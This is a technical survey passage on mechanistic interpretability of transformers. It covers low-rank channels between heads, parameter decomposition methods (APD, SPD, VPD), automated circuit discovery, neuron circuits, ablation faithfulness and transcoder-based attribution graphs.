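None of this makes the original computation low rank. Adding a rank-one update to a matrix of rank 768 leaves a matrix of rank at least 767. The update can be small because it redirects abilities that the other directions already supply. Each MLP in GPT-2 small lies on half of the 26¹² paths, so even a rank-one change to one of its matrices can affect nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ of them.

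### Heads that communicate through one or two directions

Low rank could make models easier to interpret if components used only a few directions to pass information to each other. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such channels in GPT-2 small. They started from Wang and colleagues' circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences. In that circuit, a duplicate-token head detects that "John" has appeared before. Inhibition heads use this signal to make a later mover head attend less to "John", so it copies "Mary".

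Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for how strongly one head's output matrix, W₁, feeds a later head's matrix, W₂:

‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. For whole heads in GPT-2 small, the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then used SVD to split each earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 rank-one components and scored each one separately, which made the links between heads stand out. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate-token head fed the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

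The researchers also tested these channels by editing the weights. Deleting the top-scoring component of a single inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, though one of the four heads showed little effect. In another test, they replaced a head's output with a vector along one component's output direction. Scaling the vector one way suppressed the first name in the sentence and scaling it the other way suppressed the second, whatever the names were, so the channel carries a position rather than a particular name.

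GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Splitting the earlier head in each pair into 64 components raises the number of candidate links to 608,256 for each way that one head can feed another. Once a link is found, however, researchers have to examine only one or two directions instead of a whole matrix. A serious gap in the method is that it found no low-rank channel from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, even though this interaction makes induction heads work.

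### Splitting weights by what each input uses

SVD also cannot give more components than the rank of the matrix. A matrix that stores five features in two dimensions has rank at most two, so SVD gives at most two components, while a natural description has five. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different criterion. On any given input, a network should need only some of its mechanisms, and removing the others should leave the output unchanged. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the network's weights as one long vector and trains a set of parts that add up to that vector.

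For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. Training also penalizes parts that have high rank or span many layers.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models where they knew in advance what the parts should be. In one, which stored five features in two dimensions, APD recovered five parts that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 10% too small. In another, a network with 50 neurons had to approximate 100 functions, and APD found a part for each function.

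*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identified three obstacles to using APD on real models. Each part takes as much memory as the whole network, the user has to guess k, and gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed. The replacement, SPD, uses only rank-one parts, each within a single matrix, and a matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. SPD replaces k with a direct definition of whether an input needs a part.

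Each part c gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each input, which a small trained network predicts. SPD then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can end up at any strength. The network's output should stay the same for every combination of these random numbers. A penalty proportional to the sum of gᵖ, for some positive p, pushes the importances towards zero, so a part keeps a high importance only if weakening it would change the output.

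Trying every combination matters because two parts can cancel each other out, as weights can in pruning. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

SPD recovered the parts of the five-feature toy model with almost no shrinkage. It also worked on a three-layer toy model that was hard to decompose with APD.

### A small language model in 10,000 parts

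*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model with a method called VPD. Randomly chosen strengths for the parts rarely include the most damaging combinations, so VPD also searches for the strengths that disrupt the output most. The search can weaken each part only down to its causal importance. The table lists the losses that the three methods minimise.

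| Requirement | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts add up to the weights | Squared error | Squared error | Squared error, with any remainder treated as an unneeded part |
| Parts reproduce the output | Top k parts only | Random strengths, for all matrices together and for one layer at a time | Random strengths and worst-case strengths |
| Few parts per input | Fixed k | Penalty on causal importance | Penalty on causal importance |
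| Parts are simple | Penalty on rank and number of layers | Rank one by design | Rank one by design, plus a penalty on frequent use |

The penalty on frequent use addresses a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. Suppose one part writes the vector u when the input lies along v₁, and another writes the same u when it lies along v₂. Their sum is

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which is still rank one, even if the two triggers have nothing to do with each other. VPD therefore multiplies a part's importance on each token by log₂(1 + its total importance over the batch). A part that is fully important on 100 tokens costs 100 × log₂ 101, or about 666, while two parts used on 50 tokens each cost about 567 together. It pays to split them.

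The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were ever noticeably used. On average, 205 of those, or 2.1%, were important at each token position. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers allowed VPD between half and four times as many parts, which suggests that it reflects the model and not just VPD's settings.

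Some matrices needed very few directions. The query matrix in the second layer could have had rank 768, but VPD used only 15 parts for it and 48 for the key matrix. Most of these parts spanned several heads. One pair, active at nearly every position, directed attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing its contribution disrupted this attention in all of them. Analyzing each head separately would therefore find the same mechanism several times.

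The decomposition is far from exact. With every part switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important parts, it was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A worst-case search moved the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps (zero would mean no change), so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts still severely disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an extensive search can exploit noise that would never matter in practice, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

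How sparse the model appears depends heavily on the test a set of parts must pass. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that would predict "her" with everything else switched off, and found one with six parts, which gave the word a probability of 0.895. But a worst-case choice of strengths for the other parts reduced this to below 0.0005. When the researchers required the set to withstand such choices, it grew to 150 parts and gave "her" a probability of 0.443 in the worst case. The six parts were enough to promote "her", but not to suppress the competing predictions that other parts could produce. Any circuit search that only checks whether the chosen parts work alone could underestimate the number needed in the same way.

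### Objections to parameter decomposition

One objection is that requiring the parts to add up to the original weights can rule out a natural description of a matrix. Suppose a matrix leaves every vector unchanged in the earlier example, where three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An obvious description has three parts, each copying one feature, but these add up to 1.5 times the matrix. Scaling each part by two thirds corrects the sum, but then each part copies its feature at only two thirds strength. A method that requires the parts to add up to the weights has to treat this matrix as a single mechanism.

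Similarly, in the toy model with 50 neurons and 100 functions, SPD split the first MLP matrix into 100 parts, one for each function, but left the second as a single block of rank 50. In an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a critic argued that the second matrix was the interesting one and that the method had revealed nothing about it. A defender replied that the network uses that matrix as one linear map, so splitting it by feature would describe structure that isn't there. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to describe the mechanism, but the reader still has to make sense of a block of rank 50. Both agreed that this toy model was a poorer test than its designers had hoped.

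In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, another critic suggested that VPD depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens. The researchers replied with a counterexample, the pair of parts for attending to recent tokens, which the model uses almost everywhere. They conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were active at every position.

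The strongest evidence against VPD comes from larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models. A language model judge saw four text examples that activated one part and one that activated a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. The judge was right 37% of the time for parts from GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the parts most closely tied to a chosen feature was also no more precise than removing random ones. On a similar test, Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD's parts about as interpretable as transcoder features, but they used their own four-layer model and decomposed all its matrices together. VPD might still work on larger models with different settings, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

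Cao and colleagues propose tying each part to a feature in the network's activations and training the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, so that the training signal doesn't have to travel back from the end of the model. Their parts scored between 57% and 68% on the same test. In GPT-2 small, the parts also recovered much of the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences. Deleting one pair of query and key parts from head 8.6 largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. Cao and colleagues left out the losses that make VPD's parts withstand removal in arbitrary combinations, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Their parts are easier to label, but it is less certain that explanations of single inputs will fit together into an account of the whole network.

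Editing the parts is another way to check whether they are useful. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one VPD part so that their model would complete emoticons with the letter "o", as in ":o". The edit worked, and across the whole dataset it had fewer side effects than a LoRA update trained on 10 examples, though an update trained on 947 examples did better. The researchers say they picked a favourable case.

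### Factors with few connections

A rank-one part can still read from and write to all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, limit these connections by approximating a matrix W as a product AB in which most entries of both A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one unit with few inputs and outputs. The method does not need a separate network to learn which units are active, and it matched the accuracy of transcoders and a version of VPD with less than 1% of the data they used.

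The researchers replaced one MLP matrix at a time with sparse factors in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B, then searched for circuits for tasks such as the "Mary and John" sentences. At the same task performance, their circuits had fewer connections than those from the other methods. To check whether splitting the matrix was enough, they tried an exact SVD. It needed more connections, so the reduction came from the sparsity of the factors and not from low-rank units as such.

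A version that used no data stayed closer to the original weights than one fitted to typical activations, but at the sparser settings it predicted text less well. This again shows that closeness in weights is a poor predictor of closeness in behaviour. A unit with few connections can also still be hard to interpret, because a single dimension of the residual stream usually has no clear meaning. Yan and colleagues found that units in the first MLP matrix interact broadly through the nonlinearity, and they warn against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

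### Few directions can still form many paths

A small number of directions barely limits the number of paths, as VPD's parts show. The 24 matrices use 205 parts at a token position, an average of about 8.5 each. If each matrix uses eight, a path through an attention layer goes through one of eight value parts and one of eight output parts, or skips the layer, which makes 8 × 8 + 1 = 65 choices. This count leaves out the query and key parts, which only affect where heads attend. The two MLP matrices in each layer also give 65 choices, so four layers have 65⁸ paths, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. Counting whole heads and MLPs instead of parts gives only 14⁴ = 38,416 paths for the same model.

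Many of the finer paths may carry almost no signal, but a low rank doesn't show which ones. A strong link between two parts might also be a side effect of overlapping features, like the harmful links that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identifies in a one-layer transformer. Some parts are hard to name even when they clearly matter. One part on the main path to "her" in the "princess" prompt responds to female names and other text about women, but also to unrelated text, some of it apparently scientific.

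## Circuits found for particular tasks

Splitting a whole model into simple parts is difficult even when the model has only four layers. Many researchers instead pick one narrow behaviour and search for a small part of the network that can produce it. They have found circuits that use a tiny share of a model's edges, but it is less clear that the model's own computation on those tasks is equally sparse.

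### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gives a higher probability to the correct name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences, and the correct name's average probability is 49%. One way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left.

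The researchers introduced path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they reran the normal sentence, but with one head's contribution to a chosen later part of the model, such as the logits or another head's query, taken from the run on the copy. If the preference for the correct name fell sharply, the link between the head and that later part carried information needed for the task. The method treats a link as direct if it passes through no other head, even if it goes through MLPs.

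Working backwards from the logits, they arrived at 26 heads of seven kinds.

| Kind of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before and where |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the last word and steer the mover heads away from "John" |
| Mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
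| Negative mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the names they attend to |
| Backup mover heads | 8 | Do the mover heads' job if those heads are missing |

The researchers tested some of these roles in separate experiments. When they applied the mover heads' OV matrices to various names, the input name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The inhibition heads send two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.

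This account involves few chains of heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with two previous-token, two induction, two duplicate-token, four inhibition and three mover heads. Information can go from a previous-token head through an induction head and an inhibition head to a mover head in 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 48 ways. It can go from a duplicate-token head through an inhibition head to a mover head in 24 ways, which makes 72 chains. But the researchers left all 12 MLPs in place, and each chain can go through or skip each of them, which raises the number to about 295,000. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the ability, so the explanation omits something the ability depends on.

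The inhibition heads affect which tokens the mover heads attend to, so a path expansion with fixed attention patterns would hide this link, as it does for induction heads.

The smaller, 13-head circuit also shows that a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. Its logit difference is within about 0.1 of the model's, while the 26-head circuit's differs by 0.46. Wang and colleagues tested each circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from it and from the full model and comparing the results. After random removals, the model did much better than the 13-head circuit, so it must have had other heads that could compensate. The 26-head circuit passed this test but failed when they used a greedy search to choose which heads to remove. The gap between circuit and model then reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

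### Automated searches

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. Its graph has separate inputs for each head's query, key and value, which raises the number of edges in GPT-2 small from the 11,611 counted earlier to 32,491.

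ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes one incoming edge at a time and replaces the edge's value with its value from an altered prompt. If this increases the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge. Conmy and colleagues tried it on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a year after 1517. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

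ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward runs and one backward pass to compute gradients. Suppose an edge carries e on the normal prompt and e′ on the altered one, and let g be the gradient of the score with respect to what the edge carries. The estimated effect of replacing e with e′ is

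(e′ − e) · g

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two values, which is often wrong. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Even so, the method's circuits matched hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC's did.

The estimate can also miss an important edge. Suppose the score equals the edge's value up to a maximum of 1, and the edge carries 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one. Replacing the value lowers the score by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five evenly spaced points in this example, the gradient is 1 at 0.6 and zero at 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, so the average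 is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6. Circuits from both versions of the method overlapped heavily with circuits previously found by direct patching, but those from the averaged version were more faithful. Hanna and colleagues conclude that overlap with a known circuit can't replace a test of faithfulness.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as a training problem. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a number z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

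z e + (1 − z) e′

Training adjusts all the z values together so that the predictions stay close to the original model's while most of the values fall to zero. A cut-off then sets each z to 0 or 1. Because the values change together, the method can account for interactions that testing one edge at a time would miss.

Choosing deletions by optimisation can create abilities that a network never had, as the pruning of random networks showed. Edge Pruning reduces this risk by matching the full model's predictions rather than the correct answers. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested it on two small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so they knew the circuits in advance, and it recovered both circuits exactly.

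They then compared the three methods on "Mary and John" sentences from 30 templates, with each circuit keeping about 3.4% of the full model's edges. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching. Choosing between the two names at random would give about 0.69. Edge attribution patching took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours.

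| Search | Model and task | Edges kept | Edges available | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | GPT-2 small, names | 1,041 | 32,491 | 3.2% |
| ACDC | GPT-2 small, years | 68 | 32,491 | 0.2% |
| All three automated methods, at equal size | GPT-2 small, names | about 1,100 | 32,491 | 3.4% |
| Edge Pruning | CodeLlama-13B, logic with instructions | 1,041 | 3,872,820 | 0.03% |
| Edge Pruning | CodeLlama-13B, logic with worked examples | 1,464 | 3,872,820 | 0.04% |

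It is a coincidence that two of the circuits have 1,041 edges each. The share of edges kept is about a hundred times smaller in CodeLlama-13B than in the GPT-2 small circuits for names, but the number kept is about the same. The share falls because the number of available edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. For someone reading the circuit, the number of edges matters more than the share.

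The CodeLlama circuits evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". With instructions, the circuit was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. The two gave the same answer on only 90% of problems, so the circuit made some mistakes that the full model did not. Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only fragments of these circuits, including a pair of heads that seems to combine the values on either side of "and" or "or".

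### Circuits of features and neurons

A head or an MLP may do many unrelated things, so even a small circuit made of them can be hard to understand. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues used features as nodes instead. They obtained these from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. A classifier generalised better after a person removed the features in its circuit that seemed irrelevant to its task. The paper also describes an automatic system that found thousands of circuits.

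Learned features introduce errors because they only approximate the model's activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether learned features are needed. They used a benchmark from Marks and colleagues in which Llama 3.1 8B has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" needs "have", not "has". For each candidate circuit, they replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with that unit's average over the dataset.

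Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control Llama 3.1 8B's choice of verb. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and they count a neuron separately at each token position. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing only those neurons from the model almost eliminated that preference. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

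Earlier work had found neurons to be much worse, and Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices. One is where to measure the MLP. Earlier comparisons used its output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons and returned them to the width of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which creates pressure during training to align useful features with single neurons. The same pressure doesn't apply to the output's dimensions. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

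The other choice is how to measure each neuron's importance. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each MLP's nonlinear function at their values for the current prompt. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by the gradient of the score in this simplified model. The simplified model is still nonlinear because each MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input. For a product ab, adding each factor times its gradient gives a·b + b·a = 2ab, double the true value, so RelP halves the gradient at each such product. RelP takes one backward pass. The averaged-gradient method they compared it with used ten and found larger neuron circuits.

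The connections between neurons were much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They needed to keep about 100,000 connections, or 100 per neuron, to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour. A person may therefore be able to read a list of a few hundred neurons even when a diagram of their connections is too large to follow.

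In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found that their learned features did better than neurons. But they chose neurons whose activation passed a threshold, and a strongly active neuron need not affect the answer. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that were active in every dataset they traced and seemed to carry no information about the task. An activation threshold could include such neurons for every prompt while excluding a weakly active neuron that determines the verb.

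Anthropic also used a different kind of learned feature, taken from cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLPs, while Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features. The two findings are therefore compatible. Settling the dispute would require scoring neurons and cross-layer transcoder features in the same way, on the same model and prompts.

Arora and colleagues tried one of Anthropic's examples, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state.

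These results show that some neurons have readable roles, but they come from a hand-picked tenth of the circuit. Automatic descriptions can also mislead. The description of one of the most important neurons for verb agreement mentioned the Portuguese word "podem", and it became clear that the neuron tracks plural subjects only after a closer look at the text that activates it.

### Small models trained for one task

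Circuit searches can be tested more cleanly on a model trained for a single task, because researchers know all the data and can often work out the best possible strategy. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* studies a two-layer transformer that predicts sequences of ten possible states. A fixed set of random rules generates the training sequences, and each rule gives the probability of every state following every other. The model can either memorise these rules or estimate the probabilities from the current sequence. In both cases it can use how often single states occur or how often one follows another, which makes four strategies.

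The researchers replaced what each edge carries with its average, one edge at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They found a different sparse circuit for each strategy. The simplest circuit uses only the first attention layer, which averages over the sequence, and the first MLP, which converts the result into a prediction. Memorising how states follow each other requires both attention layers and both MLPs. The number of training rules and the length of training determine which circuit the model uses. With slight changes, the circuits kept much of the model's performance when the researchers switched off everything outside them.

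In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained three ten-layer transformers, each starting from different random weights, to convert numbers to other bases. For example, given the number 255, base 16 and digit position 0, the model should output 15. The models averaged 99.8% accuracy on new combinations of number and base.

Darade and Thorat searched for the token positions that must pass information to each other. The resulting circuits kept 28% of the possible relations between positions, and 17 of the 18 relations found in any of the three models appeared in all of them. Changing the search thresholds made little difference. However, the error rate rose from about 0.2% to 6.6%. Darade and Thorat present the circuits as sufficient for most of the performance and do not claim that the circuits are unique or as small as possible.

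The answer is the whole part of N/Bᴰ, reduced modulo B, where N is the number, B the base and D the digit position. The circuit carries N, B and D to the output positions mostly separately. A simple linear readout could recover N/Bᴰ very accurately from the residual stream at the token for D, which could wrongly suggest that the model calculates the quotient there and passes it from that token to the output. When the researchers replaced what the output positions read from the D token with values from a prompt that had a different N or B, no answers changed. With values from a prompt that had a different D, 99.8% of answers switched to match that prompt.

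These studies show that training can produce sparse, repeatable structure, at least when the units are whole layers or token positions. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so its circuits may be less sparse and repeatable.

### How size depends on the ablation and the metric

A circuit's size depends partly on what replaces the components left out of it. Suppose 10,000 neurons together indicate that a verb comes next, and another 100 indicate whether it should be plural. Replacing neurons' activations with their averages over similar sentences hardly changes the larger group, because all these sentences need a verb. A circuit of 100 neurons would then seem sufficient. Setting the left-out neurons to zero would remove the information that a verb comes next, so the circuit would need all 10,100.

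The choice of metric also affects which components are found. The difference between the logits of "have" and "has" can stay the same even if the model no longer predicts a verb. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed the negative mover heads in the "Mary and John" circuit when it used the difference between the names' logits. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. ACDC also perfectly recovered two circuits compiled from known programs when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from altered inputs.

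Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) surveyed ablation methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that apparently minor changes to the ablation could greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They argue that the ablation helps determine what task the circuit has to perform.

An experiment that compares two sets of prompts finds the parts of the network that respond to the difference between them, which may be exactly what the researcher wants to know. A small circuit found this way is informative, because the difference could have been spread evenly over the whole network, but it does not show that the whole computation is sparse. When Kervadec and colleagues set the edges outside the circuit to zero and tried to match the full set of predictions, they needed far more edges than they did for the top prediction alone.

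### Backup components

Ablation can also change how the rest of the network behaves. When Wang and colleagues removed all three mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, called backup heads, took over, an effect known as self-repair. Four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like mover heads before the removal, while the others had more varied roles. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout causes self-repair, and Lad and colleagues suspect that it also makes GPT-2 robust to deleted layers.

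Self-repair makes important components look unimportant. Suppose either of two heads can supply the correct name on its own. Removing one at a time never changes the answer, so a method that scores each head separately would rate both as useless. ACDC would remove whichever head it reached first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of the search affected the result.

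Researchers can look for backups by removing groups of components, and they can add the ones they find to the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit with backups included still contained only 26 of the 144 heads, so self-repair doesn't make sparse explanations impossible. But the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, and greedy removals showed that Wang and colleagues had not accounted for every interaction.

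### Several circuits for one behaviour

If components can replace each other, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. With 20 interchangeable pairs, for instance, choosing one component from each pair would give 2²⁰, or about a million, equally good circuits.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on GPT-2 small for each of three tasks, changing only the random starting values of the search. The circuits were almost equal in size and faithfulness, but in a typical pair, only 50–70% of the combined edges appeared in both circuits. An explanation based on a single run may therefore rely partly on edges that another run would have left out.

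The overlap is still far too large to be chance. Two random circuits that each kept 2.5% of the edges would overlap by only about 1% on the same measure. Bhaskar and colleagues removed edges one at a time from both the circuit and the full model, and found that the edges that mattered most to the model also mattered to the circuit. The edges that recur in every run may therefore be a more reliable basis for an explanation than any single circuit.

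Darade and Thorat's closer agreement, 17 of 18 relations, is not directly comparable. They compared separately trained models, which is a harder test, but each of their relations can cover several layers, so two circuits can match even if different components carry information between the same positions.

A search can find a circuit even where none should exist. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and two other methods on control networks that lacked the trained ability. All three methods matched the trained networks much better than they matched the controls, but when the other two replaced activations with zeros, they still made some progress on the controls. Running the same search on a control network helps show how much of a result comes from the method.

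### Narrow prompts

The prompts in these experiments are very uniform. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, the model finds the right name by rejecting the repeated one, so it should struggle when both names are repeated. They tested this by adding a middle sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. In a control where the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

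The result supports the circuit, because the circuit correctly predicted a failure on prompts other than those used to find it. But the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. Wang and colleagues also note that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

Circuits can partly carry over to a new prompt format. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit in CodeLlama using instructions and another using worked examples, then tested each on the other format. The instruction circuit scored 74.5% with worked examples, compared with the full model's 89.25%. The worked-example circuit scored 75.75% with instructions, compared with the full model's 82%. Both circuits therefore captured something general about the task but lacked edges that the model uses in the other format.

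Even a perfect circuit for every task could leave the whole model hard to understand. If each task used 1,000 of CodeLlama-13B's 3,872,820 edges and no two tasks shared any, fewer than 4,000 tasks would use them all. If the tasks shared most of their edges, the circuits would use far fewer edges in total, but researchers might have to explain several functions for each shared edge.

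## Attribution graphs of single prompts

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one token on one prompt, starting from all the features that were active. To find a task circuit, by contrast, researchers have to choose a task and write many similar prompts for it. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the current form of attribution graphs in March 2025. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

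### Transcoders

MLPs make it hard to follow one feature's effect on another, because a feature usually involves many neurons and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* by using transcoders, which are wide networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input while using only a few units at a time. Each unit is a feature that reads a single direction in the residual stream and, when active, writes another.

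Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let xₙ be the residual stream at layer n and yₙ the output of the original MLP there. The transcoder computes feature activations aₙ and an estimate ŷₙ of the MLP's output:

aₙ = JumpReLU(Rₙ xₙ)

ŷₙ = W₁ₙ a₁ + W₂ₙ a₂ + … + Wₙₙ aₙ

JumpReLU outputs its input if the input exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise. The matrix Rₙ holds the directions that the features of layer n read, and Wₘₙ holds what the features of layer m write to layer n.

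Training minimises the sum of two losses. One is the squared error ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖², added up over all layers. The other is a sparsity penalty,

λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖wᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ is everything it writes to all layers, joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function starts at zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active feature costs about λ no matter how strong it is. The penalty therefore roughly counts active features.

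The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, and its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded the easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

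Two corrections adapt the transcoder-based model to a particular prompt. The first adds back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate at every layer and token position. The second fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These corrections force the model's output to match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that both models work the same way.

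In the corrected model, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold. The attribution graph has a node for each active feature at each position, each input token, each error correction and each of the most likely output tokens. An edge's strength is the activation of its source multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 2 to that feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't identify what caused the errors.

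The weight of an edge is a sum over all the computational paths through attention heads and bypasses that connect its two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, features separated by ten attention layers are connected by 13¹⁰ such paths, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹, before counting token positions. The method computes the sum with a backward pass, without listing the paths. An attribution graph is much smaller than a full path expansion partly because it combines these paths into a single edge.

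### An acronym, step by step

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the features active on "Digital" respond to that word in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues group them by hand into one "supernode".

The simplified graph has three main paths, one for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right place. "Digital" and "Analytics" both feed features that promote tokens starting with "DA", and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". A direct edge involving only attention heads also connects each word to the output. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the "N" is already there.

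The researchers tested this account by reversing the sign of each group's activation in the original model. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the "DA" features, as expected from the graph. Reversing the single feature that promotes "A" in the second position barely changed the output, but multiplying that feature's activation by −5 did change the output.

These tests are less demanding than they look. Because the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next was almost certain to match the graph, and mainly the later effects in a chain could contradict it. The researchers also chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect on the output.

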